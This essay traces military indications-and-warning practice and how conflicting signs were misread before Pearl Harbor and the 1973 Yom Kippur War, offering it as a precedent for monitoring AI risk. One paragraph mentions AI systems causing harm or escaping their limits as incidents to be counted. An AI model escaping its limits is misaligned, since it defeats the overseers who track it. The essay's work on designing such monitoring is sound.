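# When Warning Signs Disagree: Military Indications and Warning as a Precedent for AI Monitoring

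## What do warning analysts watch, and how can the signs disagree?

Indications and warning is the branch of intelligence work that looks for signs of a coming hostile act and warns decision-makers in time for them to respond. It assumes that a state must take certain steps before going to war, such as moving troops and ammunition, calling up reservists and issuing orders. Some of this activity is visible from outside. Warning analysts list the steps they expect, watch for them, and judge from the part they see whether an attack is likely. Before most surprise attacks, some of what they saw pointed to peace.

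Much of what outsiders know about the practice comes from Cynthia Grabo. US Army intelligence recruited her shortly after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and she specialised in warning from 1949 until her career ended some thirty years later. In the early 1970s she wrote a classified three-volume textbook, which she condensed for the public in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002). She is an advocate of the method, and some of her claims for it need care. In the introduction she credits analysts who used it with forecasting the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950, but in a later chapter she concedes that US intelligence was not even alert to the possibility when the attack came.

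### From Pearl Harbor to the Watch Committee

Warning of surprise attack became a specialty of its own only in the late 1940s. Pearl Harbor had shown Americans in 1941 that a war could begin without a declaration or the usual preliminaries, and long-range weapons made another such attack more frightening. The first lists of warning signs followed the communist coup in Prague in February 1948. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* (Sayle, 2025) recounts that British analysts who feared the Red Army would seize Berlin drew up a checklist and shared it with the Americans, who produced a list of 112 items. The British then trimmed that list to 81. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin later that year, President Truman, faced with competing reports about Stalin's aims, is supposed to have asked who was keeping track of all these indications, though Sayle thinks the story may well be apocryphal.

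For some time, nobody in the US government had the specific job of watching for signs of attack. In late 1949 the US agencies agreed to appoint "Check List officers" who would meet informally, but the Army soon judged this inadequate. Officials were still negotiating the charter of a formal committee when North Korean tanks crossed the border in June 1950. By the end of that year the government had a Watch Committee, which included members from each of the main intelligence agencies and reported every week on signs of hostile Soviet or allied intentions. In May 1954 the agencies revised the committee's mission and set up a permanent staff, the National Indications Center, to support it. A letter in the files of the CIA (1954) describes the revised mission as providing the "earliest possible warning" of hostile action.

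Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an insider's account that was once secret, describes how the two bodies worked. The Center had a staff of 25 and an intelligence officer on duty around the clock. From Friday to Monday, its staff and the agencies sifted incoming reports. Each agency held a preliminary meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning, the committee reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and drafted its conclusions in the same meeting. Analysts in every major agency commented on the draft on Thursday, and the printed report went out on Friday. Patton admits that the procedure was ponderous, but he thought it accustomed the agencies to arguing out small points together, so that they could agree quickly in a crisis. Conclusions sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was summoned.

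A 1950s draft of the committee's rules, the CIA's *Addition to Propose Draft Terms of Reference Watch Committee of the IAC* (the IAC was the board on which the agencies sat), called for the report to include, as opposing views, any differences that members could not readily reconcile. The committee lasted until 1975. Responsibility for warning later passed to a single senior official, the national intelligence officer for warning. The director of national intelligence eliminated that post in 2011 (Kimmelman, 2017, *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence*).

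### Indicators, indications and the list

An indicator is a step that analysts expect an adversary to take before an attack and list in advance as something to watch for. An indication is evidence that the step is happening. For example, if "recall of reservists" is an indicator on the list, a reliable report that reservists are arriving at a depot is an indication. The evidence can be almost anything, including a photograph, a broadcast, an agent's report or the absence of something normal, and it can point towards war, point away from it, or be ambiguous. People outside the trade often use the two words interchangeably.

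Grabo gives three sources for the entries on an indicator list. The first is logic and long precedent, which yield general entries, since every army must supply its forces and give the order to attack. The second is the country's military doctrine, which yields more specific entries because officers in a crisis mostly do what they were taught in military schools. The third and best is the country's conduct in a recent crisis that ended in fighting, because the analyst knows those preparations were genuine. Analysts refined their Soviet lists after watching the preparations for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Patton adds that analysts should ask whether a state would take each step only, or most likely, after it had decided on war.

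The lists grew long. One that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, holds has separate sections for a general war and for an atomic air attack on the continental United States. Patton planned further lists for particular observers, including one for embassy staff going about their day in Moscow and one for travellers looking out of a train window. The entries could be homely. *Indications of Russian Preparations for War*, a top-secret list, has the building of landing craft in large numbers, faster refits at shipyards and the construction of underground factories. A short list for an army preparing a ground attack, put together from Grabo's and Patton's examples, might look like this:

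| Indicator: the expected step | Indication: evidence that it is happening |
|---|---|
| Mobilisation of reserves | The army keeps reservists beyond the three months that peacetime law allows |
| Transport for mobilised units | Units take trucks from local civilian enterprises |
| Deployment to attack positions | Large ground units appear in forward areas near the border |
| Supply for combat | A unit in the crisis area hands out its basic load of ammunition |
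| Change to wartime command | Military districts become field armies |
| Civil defence | Subway stations close and fire engines are missing from their usual stations |
| Political preparation | Leaders suddenly cancel planned trips |

Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a comprehensive indicator list, and intelligence agencies will detect even fewer. The steps also do not reliably happen in order. Patton's colleagues sorted indicators into four phases, from long-range preparations to steps immediately before an attack, but Grabo reports that most later lists dropped such divisions. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, and one regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May, more than three months before the invasion.

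In the early 1950s, staff at the US Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs tallied indications on a wall-mounted board. They added a plug for each indication, and as plugs accumulated against an indicator, its colour changed from yellow to red to black. Sayle relates that G. G. Crean, who chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, inspected the board in March 1954 and was unconvinced. The board gave every indication equal weight. It could display a new airfield but hardly a political situation, and old plugs stayed in without anyone reassessing them. Crean pointed out that the whole board might turn black without a war following. Grabo, an advocate of indicator lists, reached much the same view: "The mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning".

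### Strategic and tactical warning

Analysts have more time to argue about the signs when they see them early. In *Warning Intelligence*, a short 1987 monograph, Grabo defines tactical warning as notice that an attack is under way, or so close that the forces are in motion or beyond recall. It serves the commander on the spot. Strategic warning comes early enough for a government to take countermeasures, and ideally to prevent the attack. It is a judgment that an attack is probable at some point, and it need not include a date. The boundary between the two is loose. In her earlier textbook, Grabo asks, without answering, whether a warning in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, only hours before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, would have been tactical or strategic.

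Conflicting signs are mainly a problem for strategic warning, because the evidence is still indirect at that stage. In the 1950s, the time to resolve them was also shrinking. Sayle cites a 1954 US estimate that there would be between thirty days and six months of warning if the Soviet Union mobilised fully before attacking. US estimators expected the warning time to fall, perhaps as early as 1957, to a few hours or to only what radar could give.

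### The forms that disagreement takes

Experienced analysts, according to Grabo, have often had too many reports and military preparations to make sense of, though people without experience of the work tend to assume that warning fails for lack of information. In a crisis, raw reports arrive together with summaries that repeat two-day-old data. Some reports are true but unimportant, others are false but would matter greatly if true, and many are never resolved, even years later. In the 1987 monograph, she observes that the abundance of signs can itself make an attack harder to believe in, since an enemy planning a surprise would hardly make it so obvious. With so much material, some of it will always contradict the rest.

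One common conflict is between political and military signs. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union massed troops around Czechoslovakia, yet many analysts expected no invasion because they believed Moscow cared more about détente, its easing of relations with the United States. Grabo's rule of thumb is that analysts lean on political signs in calm times and on military signs once relations have deteriorated, because governments can fake political signs more easily and because an extraordinary build-up of forces is the best single guide to intentions. Threats without the means to act are weak evidence, as with China's violent propaganda over Lebanon in 1958. Analysts tend to dismiss military activity in a period of calm as an exercise or a reporting error. Grabo adds that the two kinds of sign are rarely in total contradiction. Her rule is sensible, though it helps least when analysts disagree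 about whether relations have deteriorated.

Two sources can also contradict each other about the same fact. In 1965 North Vietnam's press and radio openly reported large call-ups to the armed forces, but the American count of enemy units did not show an expansion on that scale. The analysts who kept the count accepted a new unit only after they had positively identified it, so they confirmed the new units months or, in some cases, years later. The enemy propaganda had been right, although it looked like the less trustworthy source.

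A single observation can also have two explanations. Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in June 1968, two months before the invasion, ostensibly for a Warsaw Pact exercise called Sumava. Patton wanted analysts to treat every exercise as a deployment too, and as a possible rehearsal. That habit guards against deception, but if analysts followed it literally, each summer's manoeuvres would be a cause for alarm. Grabo looks instead for what exercises leave out. No army rehearses all its preparations in full, and some steps, such as full national mobilisation or the release of nuclear weapons to commanders, practically never happen in peacetime. She therefore rejects the common remark that all indicators are ambiguous, and wants analysts to ask how rare a step is.

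If analysts can establish that an expected step has not happened, they have a negative indication, which can be the most important fact in the file. For example, the Soviet Union built up its forces along the Chinese border over years, without the hurry of its 1968 movements, and Grabo treats this difference in pace as one of the main differences between the two build-ups. But analysts cannot always infer from a missing sign that no attack is coming. North Korea prepared its 1950 attack without hurry and used political deception to hide it, so the signs of urgency never appeared, and American coverage of the country was too thin for anyone to be sure what their absence meant.

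Grabo insists that the lack of a report about a step does not show that the step was not taken. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba, with tanks and entire missile units, and no rumour of the movement inside Soviet territory reached the West. Americans recognised that something unusual was under way only because the force then had to travel by ship. An analyst who had entered "no unusual troop movements in the USSR" as a sign of peace would have treated a lack of information as evidence. Analysts can also miss steps in places they watch closely. Western agencies thought they watched East Berlin better than any other part of the communist world, yet the closing of the border there in August 1961 took them almost completely by surprise.

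Because of cases like these, Grabo advises analysts to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence, and to consider listing the steps about which they cannot tell either way. When an officer in the field reports "mobilization, negative", headquarters needs to know which parts of the country he covered and whether anyone visited a reserve depot. Routine reassurance is especially deceptive. By her rough figure, things are normal about 95 percent of the time, so a daily report that all is quiet would usually be right even if no information were coming in.

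People who monitor AI systems also watch things they expect to change before a danger arrives. An AI indicator may be a model's test score or its time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Other indicators are counts of incidents in which AI systems caused harm or escaped their limits, and measures of how much AI research the systems do themselves. The military practice appeals to people who monitor AI because they too have to judge a possible future event from partial evidence, and may have to act before the evidence is complete. It also offers them a long record of cases in which the signs conflicted and the outcome is known. AI indicators can conflict in the same way. For example, a test score may climb while the incident count stays flat, and if few developers report their incidents, the flat count reflects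 a lack of information.

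## What signs conflicted before Pearl Harbor, and how were they read?

On the morning of 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii. Japan had been fighting in China for four years, was allied with Germany and Italy, and was still negotiating with the United States when the planes took off. American leaders expected Japan to start a war within days, but in Southeast Asia.

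American commanders had considered an attack on Hawaii. In January 1941 the Peruvian minister in Tokyo heard a rumour that Japan was planning one, and the US ambassador reported it. Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, passed the rumour to Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, and told him that no such move seemed imminent. In March the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii judged that the most dangerous attack on Oahu would come from the air, probably from carriers within three hundred miles. *Surprise at Pearl Harbor* (Slackman, 1981), a study for the National Park Service, describes these discussions as abstract, since apart from the rumour nobody had evidence of a Japanese plan. Most of the reports that arrived in the autumn were about other places.

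### The diplomatic messages

American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic code, which they called Purple. They showed the decoded messages, known as Magic, to a small group in Washington that included the President, the State Department and the heads of the Army and Navy. According to Slackman, a messenger carried each message to the reader and then returned it to the files, so nobody could study the messages as a set. Kimmel did not receive them. *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of the report of a 1945 Navy inquiry, found that his knowledge of the negotiations depended mainly on what Stark sent him.

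At first, the main alternative to a Japanese war with America was a Japanese war with Russia. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, and Japan might have taken the chance to seize Siberia. When the Japanese cabinet resigned in October, Stark warned Kimmel that hostilities between Japan and Russia were "a strong possibility", and added that Japan might also attack the United States and Britain. A day later he wrote privately that he did not believe the Japanese would "sail into us". Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, later recalled receiving perhaps fifty reports that Japan was about to invade Russia.

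In November Tokyo began setting deadlines in its messages. On the 5th the Navy translated a telegram telling the Japanese ambassador in Washington that he had to reach an agreement by the 25th. On the 22nd Tokyo extended the deadline to the 29th, for reasons "beyond your ability to guess", and added, "After that things are automatically going to happen." Washington could tell from the deadline roughly when to expect trouble, but not where, and Tokyo was evidently keeping the reason from its own ambassadors. The Navy's chief translator of the Purple messages, Alvin Kramer, inferred that Japan would attack the Kra Isthmus, the narrow strip of land leading from Thailand into Malaya. Reports from observers in the region of large Japanese troop convoys heading that way supported his reading.

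### The request for ship positions

Another set of messages did concern Pearl Harbor. In late September Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships were in each. On 15 November it asked for these reports at least twice a week, at irregular intervals, and with extra care for secrecy. Tokyo sent these messages in a code that the Americans treated as less important than Purple, and some waited up to two weeks for translation. Translators did not finish the November message until 3 December. The mail added to the delay. The Naval History and Heritage Command describes radio units in the Pacific that mailed routine intercepts home in a package, usually once a week from Hawaii.

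The officers in Washington who saw these requests discounted them for two reasons. Tokyo was also asking its consuls about ships at the Panama Canal, San Diego, Seattle and Manila, and Japan had a reputation for collecting as much naval information as it could. Intelligence officers also assumed that the war would begin somewhere else. Because American war plans called for the fleet to leave port as soon as war broke out, they reasoned that it would have sailed by the time any Japanese force reached Hawaii.

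*Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), by the Central Intelligence Group, summarises the intelligence findings of the congressional Joint Committee that investigated the attack. The committee did not think that Tokyo's requests to its Honolulu consulate amounted to a plan for bombing, but it held that Washington should have sent them to Hawaii. Kimmel said that they would have alerted him. How much the Japanese used the consulate's answers is unclear. Japanese officers told interrogators after the war that they had placed little importance on consular reports. But according to *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008), a former NSA historian's study of Japanese radio deception, Tokyo radioed intelligence from the consulate to the attacking force during its voyage.

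### The warnings of late November

On 24 November Stark told Kimmel and other commanders that a "surprise aggressive movement in any direction" was possible, and gave the Philippines and Guam as examples. Three days later he opened a stronger message by calling it a war warning. According to Slackman, the targets it named were the Philippines, Thailand, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. On the same day, Stark and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, sent the President a list that added Russia's Pacific coast and the road that supplied China through Burma, but neither list included Hawaii.

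Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded the Army forces responsible for defending the Hawaiian Islands, received mixed instructions. One message of 27 November told him that hostile action was possible at any moment and ordered him to carry out whatever reconnaissance he thought necessary, but said that Japan should commit the first overt act. Another that day warned of subversion, and a third on the 28th called for measures against sabotage. Short therefore prepared for sabotage and reported that he had done so, and nobody in Washington told him that this was not enough.

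Kimmel thought his fleet was already on a war footing. He radioed the battleship force at sea to be alert, but he did not pass the warnings on to Admiral Bellinger, who was responsible for long-range air searches, and the searches did not increase. The Joint Committee found that each commander was relying on the other. Short assumed the Navy was flying distant patrols, and Kimmel assumed the Army had put its radar, guns and fighters on alert.

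### The missing carriers

Slackman regards the location of the carriers as the most important sign the Americans had, since only carriers could bring an air attack to Hawaii. The Navy relied almost entirely on radio signals to find them. Its codebreakers had worked out only about a tenth of the groups in Japan's main naval code, mostly numbers and stock phrases. Hanyok compares this to reading a foreign text with a dictionary that defines a random tenth of the words. Analysts therefore used the call signs of ships and commands to track who was calling whom and how often, and took bearings on the transmitters. A single bearing gives direction but not distance, and the naval bases at Kure and Sasebo, nearly two hundred miles apart, were on almost the same bearing from the Philippines.

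From mid-November the radio traffic showed Japan forming a large force for operations to the south. Layton told the Joint Committee that fleet commanders were talking to ports in Formosa and Indochina and that ships were working for admirals who were not their normal superiors. One or two carrier divisions seemed connected with the movement, but the others, including the four carriers of Divisions 1 and 2, were largely missing from the traffic. On 1 December the Japanese navy changed its call signs after only a month, though it normally kept them for six. The daily summary that Layton brought to Kimmel called the change a further step towards "active operations on a large scale", words that Kimmel underlined in pencil.

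The change also made the carriers harder to find. On 2 December the summary reported "almost a complete blank" on them. Analysts had partly identified over 200 of the new call signs, and none belonged to a carrier. Layton left Divisions 1 and 2 off the location sheet he drew up for Kimmel that day, because neither had appeared in the traffic for at least 15 days. Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, the headland beside Honolulu, without Layton knowing. Layton replied that he hoped someone would have sighted them before then. He took Kimmel to be stressing how little they knew, and he did not suggest that the carriers were approaching Oahu, though he told the committee he wished he had.

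Layton had several reasons to think the silence meant the carriers were in home waters. Ships in Japanese ports used low-power radio, and the shore stations passed on their messages by telegraph line, so foreign listeners heard nothing. His office had therefore always listed a ship as being in home waters when it dropped out of the traffic. Kimmel counted seven such periods of uncertainty in the previous six months. In July, when Japan moved into southern Indochina, the carriers had fallen silent, and Layton believed they had stayed at home to cover the operation. He expected them to do the same again. Japanese doctrine also supported this view, because in every exercise the Americans had followed since 1927, the main fleet waited near Japan for the US Navy to come to it.

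Grabo later advised analysts to build their indicator lists partly from doctrine and from conduct in a recent crisis, but here both were misleading. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's Combined Fleet, had dropped the old strategy that year and put the carriers under a single command. American analysts found a reference to the new command on 3 November but could not tell what it was for. The July precedent was also doubtful. According to Hanyok, two carriers sailed south towards Formosa that month under radio silence, and the British found them only because one broke silence to send an urgent message. Another history dates the incident to January.

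Layton's best argument was that nobody was calling the carriers. He told the committee that he would have thought at once of radio silence if Tokyo had been sending messages to ships that did not answer, but that the naval staff never addressed them. This argument was weaker than it looked, because since 5 November Tokyo had been sending its messages to general call signs and naming the actual recipients only inside the coded text. It kept the strike force informed through these broadcasts, repeating each message on several frequencies and expecting no reply. Listeners in Hawaii noticed the repetition and thought the Japanese were disguising how much traffic they had. The American summaries of 27 and 28 November do record messages to the carrier Shokaku and her division, although Hanyok does not say that these came from the naval staff.

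The Japanese had also supplied false evidence. Before the carriers sailed, their regular radio operators went ashore to the home bases, where they sent meaningless messages using the ships' old exercise call signs. American listeners knew these operators by their individual styles of tapping Morse code. Other aircraft took over the empty airfields so that the normal flying and radio chatter would continue. Hanyok compares the American reports with Japanese records, and the difference is large:

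| Date, 1941 | What US naval intelligence reported | Where the strike force was |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November | The flagship Akagi near Sasebo | Gathering at a remote bay in the Kuril Islands |
| 27 November | Carriers "still in the Home Waters" | A day out to sea |
| 30 November | Akagi heard near Sasebo, apparently talking to merchant ships | Nearly 1,000 miles east of the Kurils |
| 4 December | Akagi near Kure | Closing on Hawaii |
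| 7 December, hours before the attack | All six carriers at Sasebo or Kure | North of Oahu |

The reports disagreed about some of the other carriers. Rochefort's radio unit in Hawaii thought that at least one was in the Marshall Islands, partly because it had traced destroyers there that usually escorted carriers, but those destroyers had been transferred. According to the National Archives' *Prologue to Pearl Harbor* (2018), the Philippine unit reported on 27 November that it could not confirm any carriers in those islands, because its best sources placed them near Japan. The analysts were arguing about whether the carriers were near Japan or in the central Pacific, and neither side suggested the northern approach to Hawaii.

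Rochefort and Layton both denied afterwards that radio deception had fooled them. If they were right, their estimate rested on even less evidence, since the false signals were the only fresh evidence that the carriers were in port. By Grabo's later standard, they had no negative indication. That would have required someone to see the ships in harbour, and Japan kept foreign attachés and journalists away from its navy yards. They would have heard nothing from the carriers whether the ships were in port or at sea under orders not to transmit. The silence should have left the question open, but they always wrote "home waters" when they did not know where the carriers were.

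Accounts differ on how sure the agencies were. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor Who Blundered* reports that they thought the carriers were probably in home waters but were not certain. Hanyok finds no doubt about the intercepts in any of the written reports from before the attack. According to the *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995), Kimmel never told Short that the carriers were missing.

### The last five days

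On 3 December Kimmel learned that Tokyo had ordered its diplomats in Hong Kong, Singapore, Batavia, Manila, Washington and London to destroy most of their codes and burn their secret papers. A related message mentioned "purple machines", and Kimmel had to ask Layton what those were. Army and Navy experts later agreed almost unanimously that destroying codes in those circumstances meant war, and the Joint Committee blamed Kimmel for not seeing this. But the order showed only that Japan expected to break with Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and the cities on the list fit the southern offensive that everyone was watching for.

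The Americans worked hard that week to hear another signal. Tokyo had told its embassies that it might announce a break in relations through a false weather report, with "east wind rain" standing for the United States. Whether anyone heard it is still in dispute. One officer, Laurence Safford, said the Navy had picked it up, but every other witness said it had not. Even a confirmed signal would have added little, because it would not have given the place or time of an attack.

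On 6 December the FBI gave Army and Navy intelligence in Hawaii a transcript of a telephone call between Japan and a member of the Mori family in Honolulu. The caller in Japan asked about daily flights, searchlights and the number of ships in harbour. The two also discussed flowers, which the FBI suspected was code. When an assistant intelligence officer brought the transcript to Short that evening, Short and his intelligence chief told him he was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". The Navy set it aside for its Japanese linguists, and Kimmel did not see it until after the attack.

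The next morning, about three hours before the bombs fell, Washington received the last decoded message. The President observed that the Japanese seemed to be about to break off negotiations. Off Pearl Harbor, a destroyer reported attacking a submarine. According to an official report printed in the hearings of the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, Admiral Bloch, who commanded the naval district, considered whether this might be the start of an attack but dismissed the idea because of many similar recent reports. Army radar operators then picked up the incoming planes 130 miles out. The officer who took their call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

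By this stage the evidence was physical and close, but officers still had a harmless explanation for it. Bloch had some reason to doubt the submarine report, because one more was weak evidence by itself if nearly all earlier ones had come to nothing. But he was judging it after a war warning and an order to destroy codes, when a real submarine was much more likely than it had been a month before. Even after the attack, the old estimate affected the search for the strike force. American direction finders could not tell whether the force's first radio message came from north or south of the island, and Kimmel eventually sent search planes south, partly because of the earlier reports of carriers in the Marshalls.

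### Wohlstetter's signals and noise

The best-known explanation of the failure comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US military. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) divides the evidence into signals, which pointed to what Japan was actually going to do, and noise, the irrelevant or false clues that led analysts to expect something else. She argued that the signals were there but scattered among several agencies. Some were lost among reports about Siberia and Southeast Asia, bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. The signals look clear now because we know which ones mattered, but analysts in November 1941 had to judge each report without knowing that.

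Wohlstetter held that expectations, as well as the volume of information, determined which signals people noticed. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling calls this a "poverty of expectations", meaning "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". For example, Washington had the requests for ship positions but did not think them worth sending to Hawaii. Short was warned of both war and sabotage, and acted on the sabotage warning, which matched what his intelligence staff usually worried about. Wohlstetter also found that American and Japanese estimates of the risks to Japan were the same, but the Americans wrongly concluded that Japan would therefore not take them.

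The word "noise" can mislead, however, because most of the reports about the south were accurate. Japan did attack Malaya, Thailand and the Dutch East Indies. Those reports counted against an attack on Hawaii only if Japan had to choose between the two, and senior American officials generally believed that Japan could not mount large offensives in several distant places at once. Army intelligence estimated that Japan was building 200 combat aircraft a month, when it was building 426. Without the belief that Japan had to choose, officials could have read the convoys and the missing carriers as parts of one plan, and much of the conflict between the signs would have disappeared.

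### Could better analysis have been enough?

The main objection to Wohlstetter is that the Americans had not collected the signals they needed. The historian of codebreaking David Kahn (1991), in *The intelligence failure of Pearl Harbor*, and others have made this argument. No intercepted message named Pearl Harbor as the target, so on this view even skilled analysis of the messages could not have identified it.

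The Purple messages never mentioned an attack on Hawaii, and Japanese diplomats did not know of the plan. The orders to the fleet went out in the naval code, which the Americans could not yet read. Layton told the Joint Committee that reading enough of the enemy's messages could prevent a surprise. "We did it at Midway", he said, referring to the battle of June 1942. He also gave figures on how hard it is to find carriers by other means. Of 72 major American carrier raids during the war that might have achieved surprise, 21 surprised the Japanese completely and 32 partly, although the Japanese were at war and looking for them. Rochefort did not think the diplomatic messages would have changed anything in Hawaii. In an interview quoted by Station HYPO (2018), a blog on naval codebreaking, he said his unit could only have warned Kimmel, who would have acted on instructions from Washington.

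Strictly speaking, the Peruvian rumour is an exception to the claim that no signal named the target, though it arrived eleven months early and nobody confirmed it. The requests for ship positions and the Mori call also named Pearl Harbor as a place of interest. The Joint Committee concluded that Kimmel and Short had enough information to make a correct estimate. Kimmel disagreed, and the Army inquiry's *Critical Period* quotes his 1944 statement that no intelligence had given reason to expect an attack there. The committee reached its verdict knowing what had happened, and even the Central Intelligence Group's sympathetic summary says that the crucial items seem much more important in hindsight.

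The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kahn's side has the better case on whether analysts could have predicted the attack. Someone with the whole file on 3 December could have said that war was days away, that at least four carriers were unaccounted for and that Tokyo was unusually curious about the ships in Pearl Harbor, but that falls well short of a forecast. The commanders still had enough evidence to search to the north, put the radar and guns on alert, and tell each other what they knew. The search might have failed anyway, because bad weather could hide ships from aircraft without radar and patrolling the whole circle around Oahu would have needed many planes.

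The explanations also overlap, because what people expect affects what they collect. American patrols searched south and west of Oahu but not north, and the Japanese could follow this pattern from the planes' radio signals. Translators gave Purple messages priority over consular ones, and some consular messages were still untranslated on 7 December, including Tokyo's first inquiry about certain of the fleet's defences at Pearl Harbor. The Americans had already intercepted that message, so whether this was a failure of collection or of analysis depends partly on how those terms are defined.

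## How was the evidence explained away before the 1973 Yom Kippur War?

At about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, when the country largely shuts down. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai and Syrian forces drove into the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in the Six-Day War of 1967. By the time the fighting stopped nineteen days later, Israel had gained the upper hand, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers had died.

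Unlike the Americans in 1941, the Israelis knew where an attack would come, but they had to judge whether one was coming. Their soldiers faced the Egyptians across the Suez Canal, their aircraft photographed both fronts, and they had an agent close to the Egyptian president. Israel kept a small standing army and relied on reservists, who needed time to reach the front. It had one division in Sinai, against the five that invaded. Its defence therefore depended on early warning, which came from a single organisation, the Military Intelligence branch of the general staff under Major General Eli Zeira. The Mossad, Israel's foreign espionage service, ran agents but had no formal responsibility for analysis.

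### The conception

Zeira's analysts worked from an assumption that Israelis later called the conception. It had two parts, according to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry led by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat. The first was that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, above all at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), which summarises work by the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, adds that Egypt was waiting for Scud missiles, to deter Israel from striking back deep into Egypt.

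Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, describes the part about Egypt as genuine Egyptian thinking, which Ashraf Marwan took from documents and discussions. Marwan was a son-in-law of the late President Nasser, a confidant of his successor, Anwar Sadat, and a Mossad agent. In this account, Sadat wanted a weapon that could hit Israeli cities, to deter Israel from bombing Cairo and keep the fighting in Sinai. The Soviet Union was slow to supply the advanced strike aircraft he wanted, and the Israelis did not expect them before 1974 or 1975.

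The assumption was reasonable when Israeli intelligence adopted it. It came from an excellent source and fitted Israel's obvious superiority in the air. It also explained why Sadat kept threatening war without starting one. He had declared 1971 the "year of decisions", but the year had passed without a major decision. Analysts could check the assumption by counting the aircraft and missiles that reached Egypt. In effect, they ranked the arrival of these weapons above all other indicators, and until the weapons came, they did not count even large troop movements as preparation for war.

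This left them exposed if the weapons arrived without their noticing or if Sadat decided to fight without them, and both happened. According to Oren, Scuds had been in Egypt since the early summer of 1973. Israeli intelligence officers argued about whether the missiles had arrived and who controlled them, and concluded that Egypt's army probably could not use them yet. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*, from the start of October, records the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, telling the Americans that Egypt and Syria might now have Scuds and that new equipment had given the Arab states the means for a strategic attack. The estimate that war was unlikely did not change.

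The more serious problem was that Sadat had decided during 1972 to fight a limited war with the weapons he already had. His army would cross the canal, hold a strip of Sinai under the protection of its anti-aircraft missiles, and so start a diplomatic process that might return the rest. This plan did not require him to destroy Israel's air force on the ground. Some Americans had considered this possibility. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a collection of documents with commentary, quotes a US estimate from May 1973 that Egypt, if it attacked, would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". The Israelis tended to think Egypt would not attack because it plainly could not win.

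### The alert of May 1973

Events in the spring of 1973 seemed to confirm the conception. Egypt held an exercise named Tahrir 23, and the Israeli army prepared for war, but Military Intelligence correctly predicted that there would be no war. *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, an Israel Hayom newspaper feature based on interviews with veterans and historians, adds that secret Israeli listening devices in Egypt had shown the movements to be a drill. Senior officials concluded that the devices could give at least 48 hours' warning of a real attack.

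But May was a weak test. The Americans believed at the time that negotiations had averted an Egyptian attack, in which case Military Intelligence may have been right for the wrong reason. Israel's preparations may also have deterred Sadat. Oren points out that Sadat could call off an attack if the Israelis mobilised, mock them for panicking, and wait for another chance. The devices had correctly identified an exercise, but nobody could know whether they would also identify an attack, because there had not been one.

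The alert still strengthened Zeira's position, because he had been right when others feared war. Calling up reservists also took workers out of the civilian economy, so another false alarm would be costly.

### The signs from late September to 6 October

The earliest signs came from human sources. In the spring, American agents obtained parts of a Syrian plan to take the Golan. In mid-September a source told the CIA that Syrian movements towards the Golan were preparations for war disguised as training, and that Egyptian and Syrian officers had planned a joint operation under the same cover. A report of 29 September described a planned attack by at least four Syrian divisions on an 80-kilometre front, and orders already issued to brigade commanders.

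On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Prime Minister Golda Meir and told her that the Syrian army was in "pre-jump positions". The Israeli public did not learn of this warning until 15 years after the war (Oren, 2022, *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*). Hussein's information came from a senior Syrian officer recruited by Jordanian intelligence, who knew where the units were but not what President Assad intended to do or when.

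On 2 October, Military Intelligence circulated a top-secret review of the Syrian plan. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes the opening, which warned, based on information received, that a major attack to occupy the Golan was expected from the end of September. Military Intelligence then discounted this information, judging that the plan was a general one the Syrians had been practising all year and that Syria did not believe it could take the Golan alone, chiefly because of its weakness in the air.

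This conclusion depended on the second part of the conception. If Syria would not attack without Egypt, and Egypt was only holding an exercise, the Syrian army could not be about to attack. But Egypt was massing troops in the same week, so the analysts' own condition for a Syrian attack might already have been met. They assumed the Egyptian build-up was harmless when they interpreted the Syrian one, and did not ask whether the Syrian build-up made that assumption less likely to be true.

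Analysts had a separate explanation for the Syrian deployment. Israeli aircraft had shot down several Syrian fighters in mid-September, and Syria might be making a show of force in response or preparing for another attack. The CIA had some evidence for this in a Syrian officer's report that the build-up was defensive, but its other human sources contradicted him.

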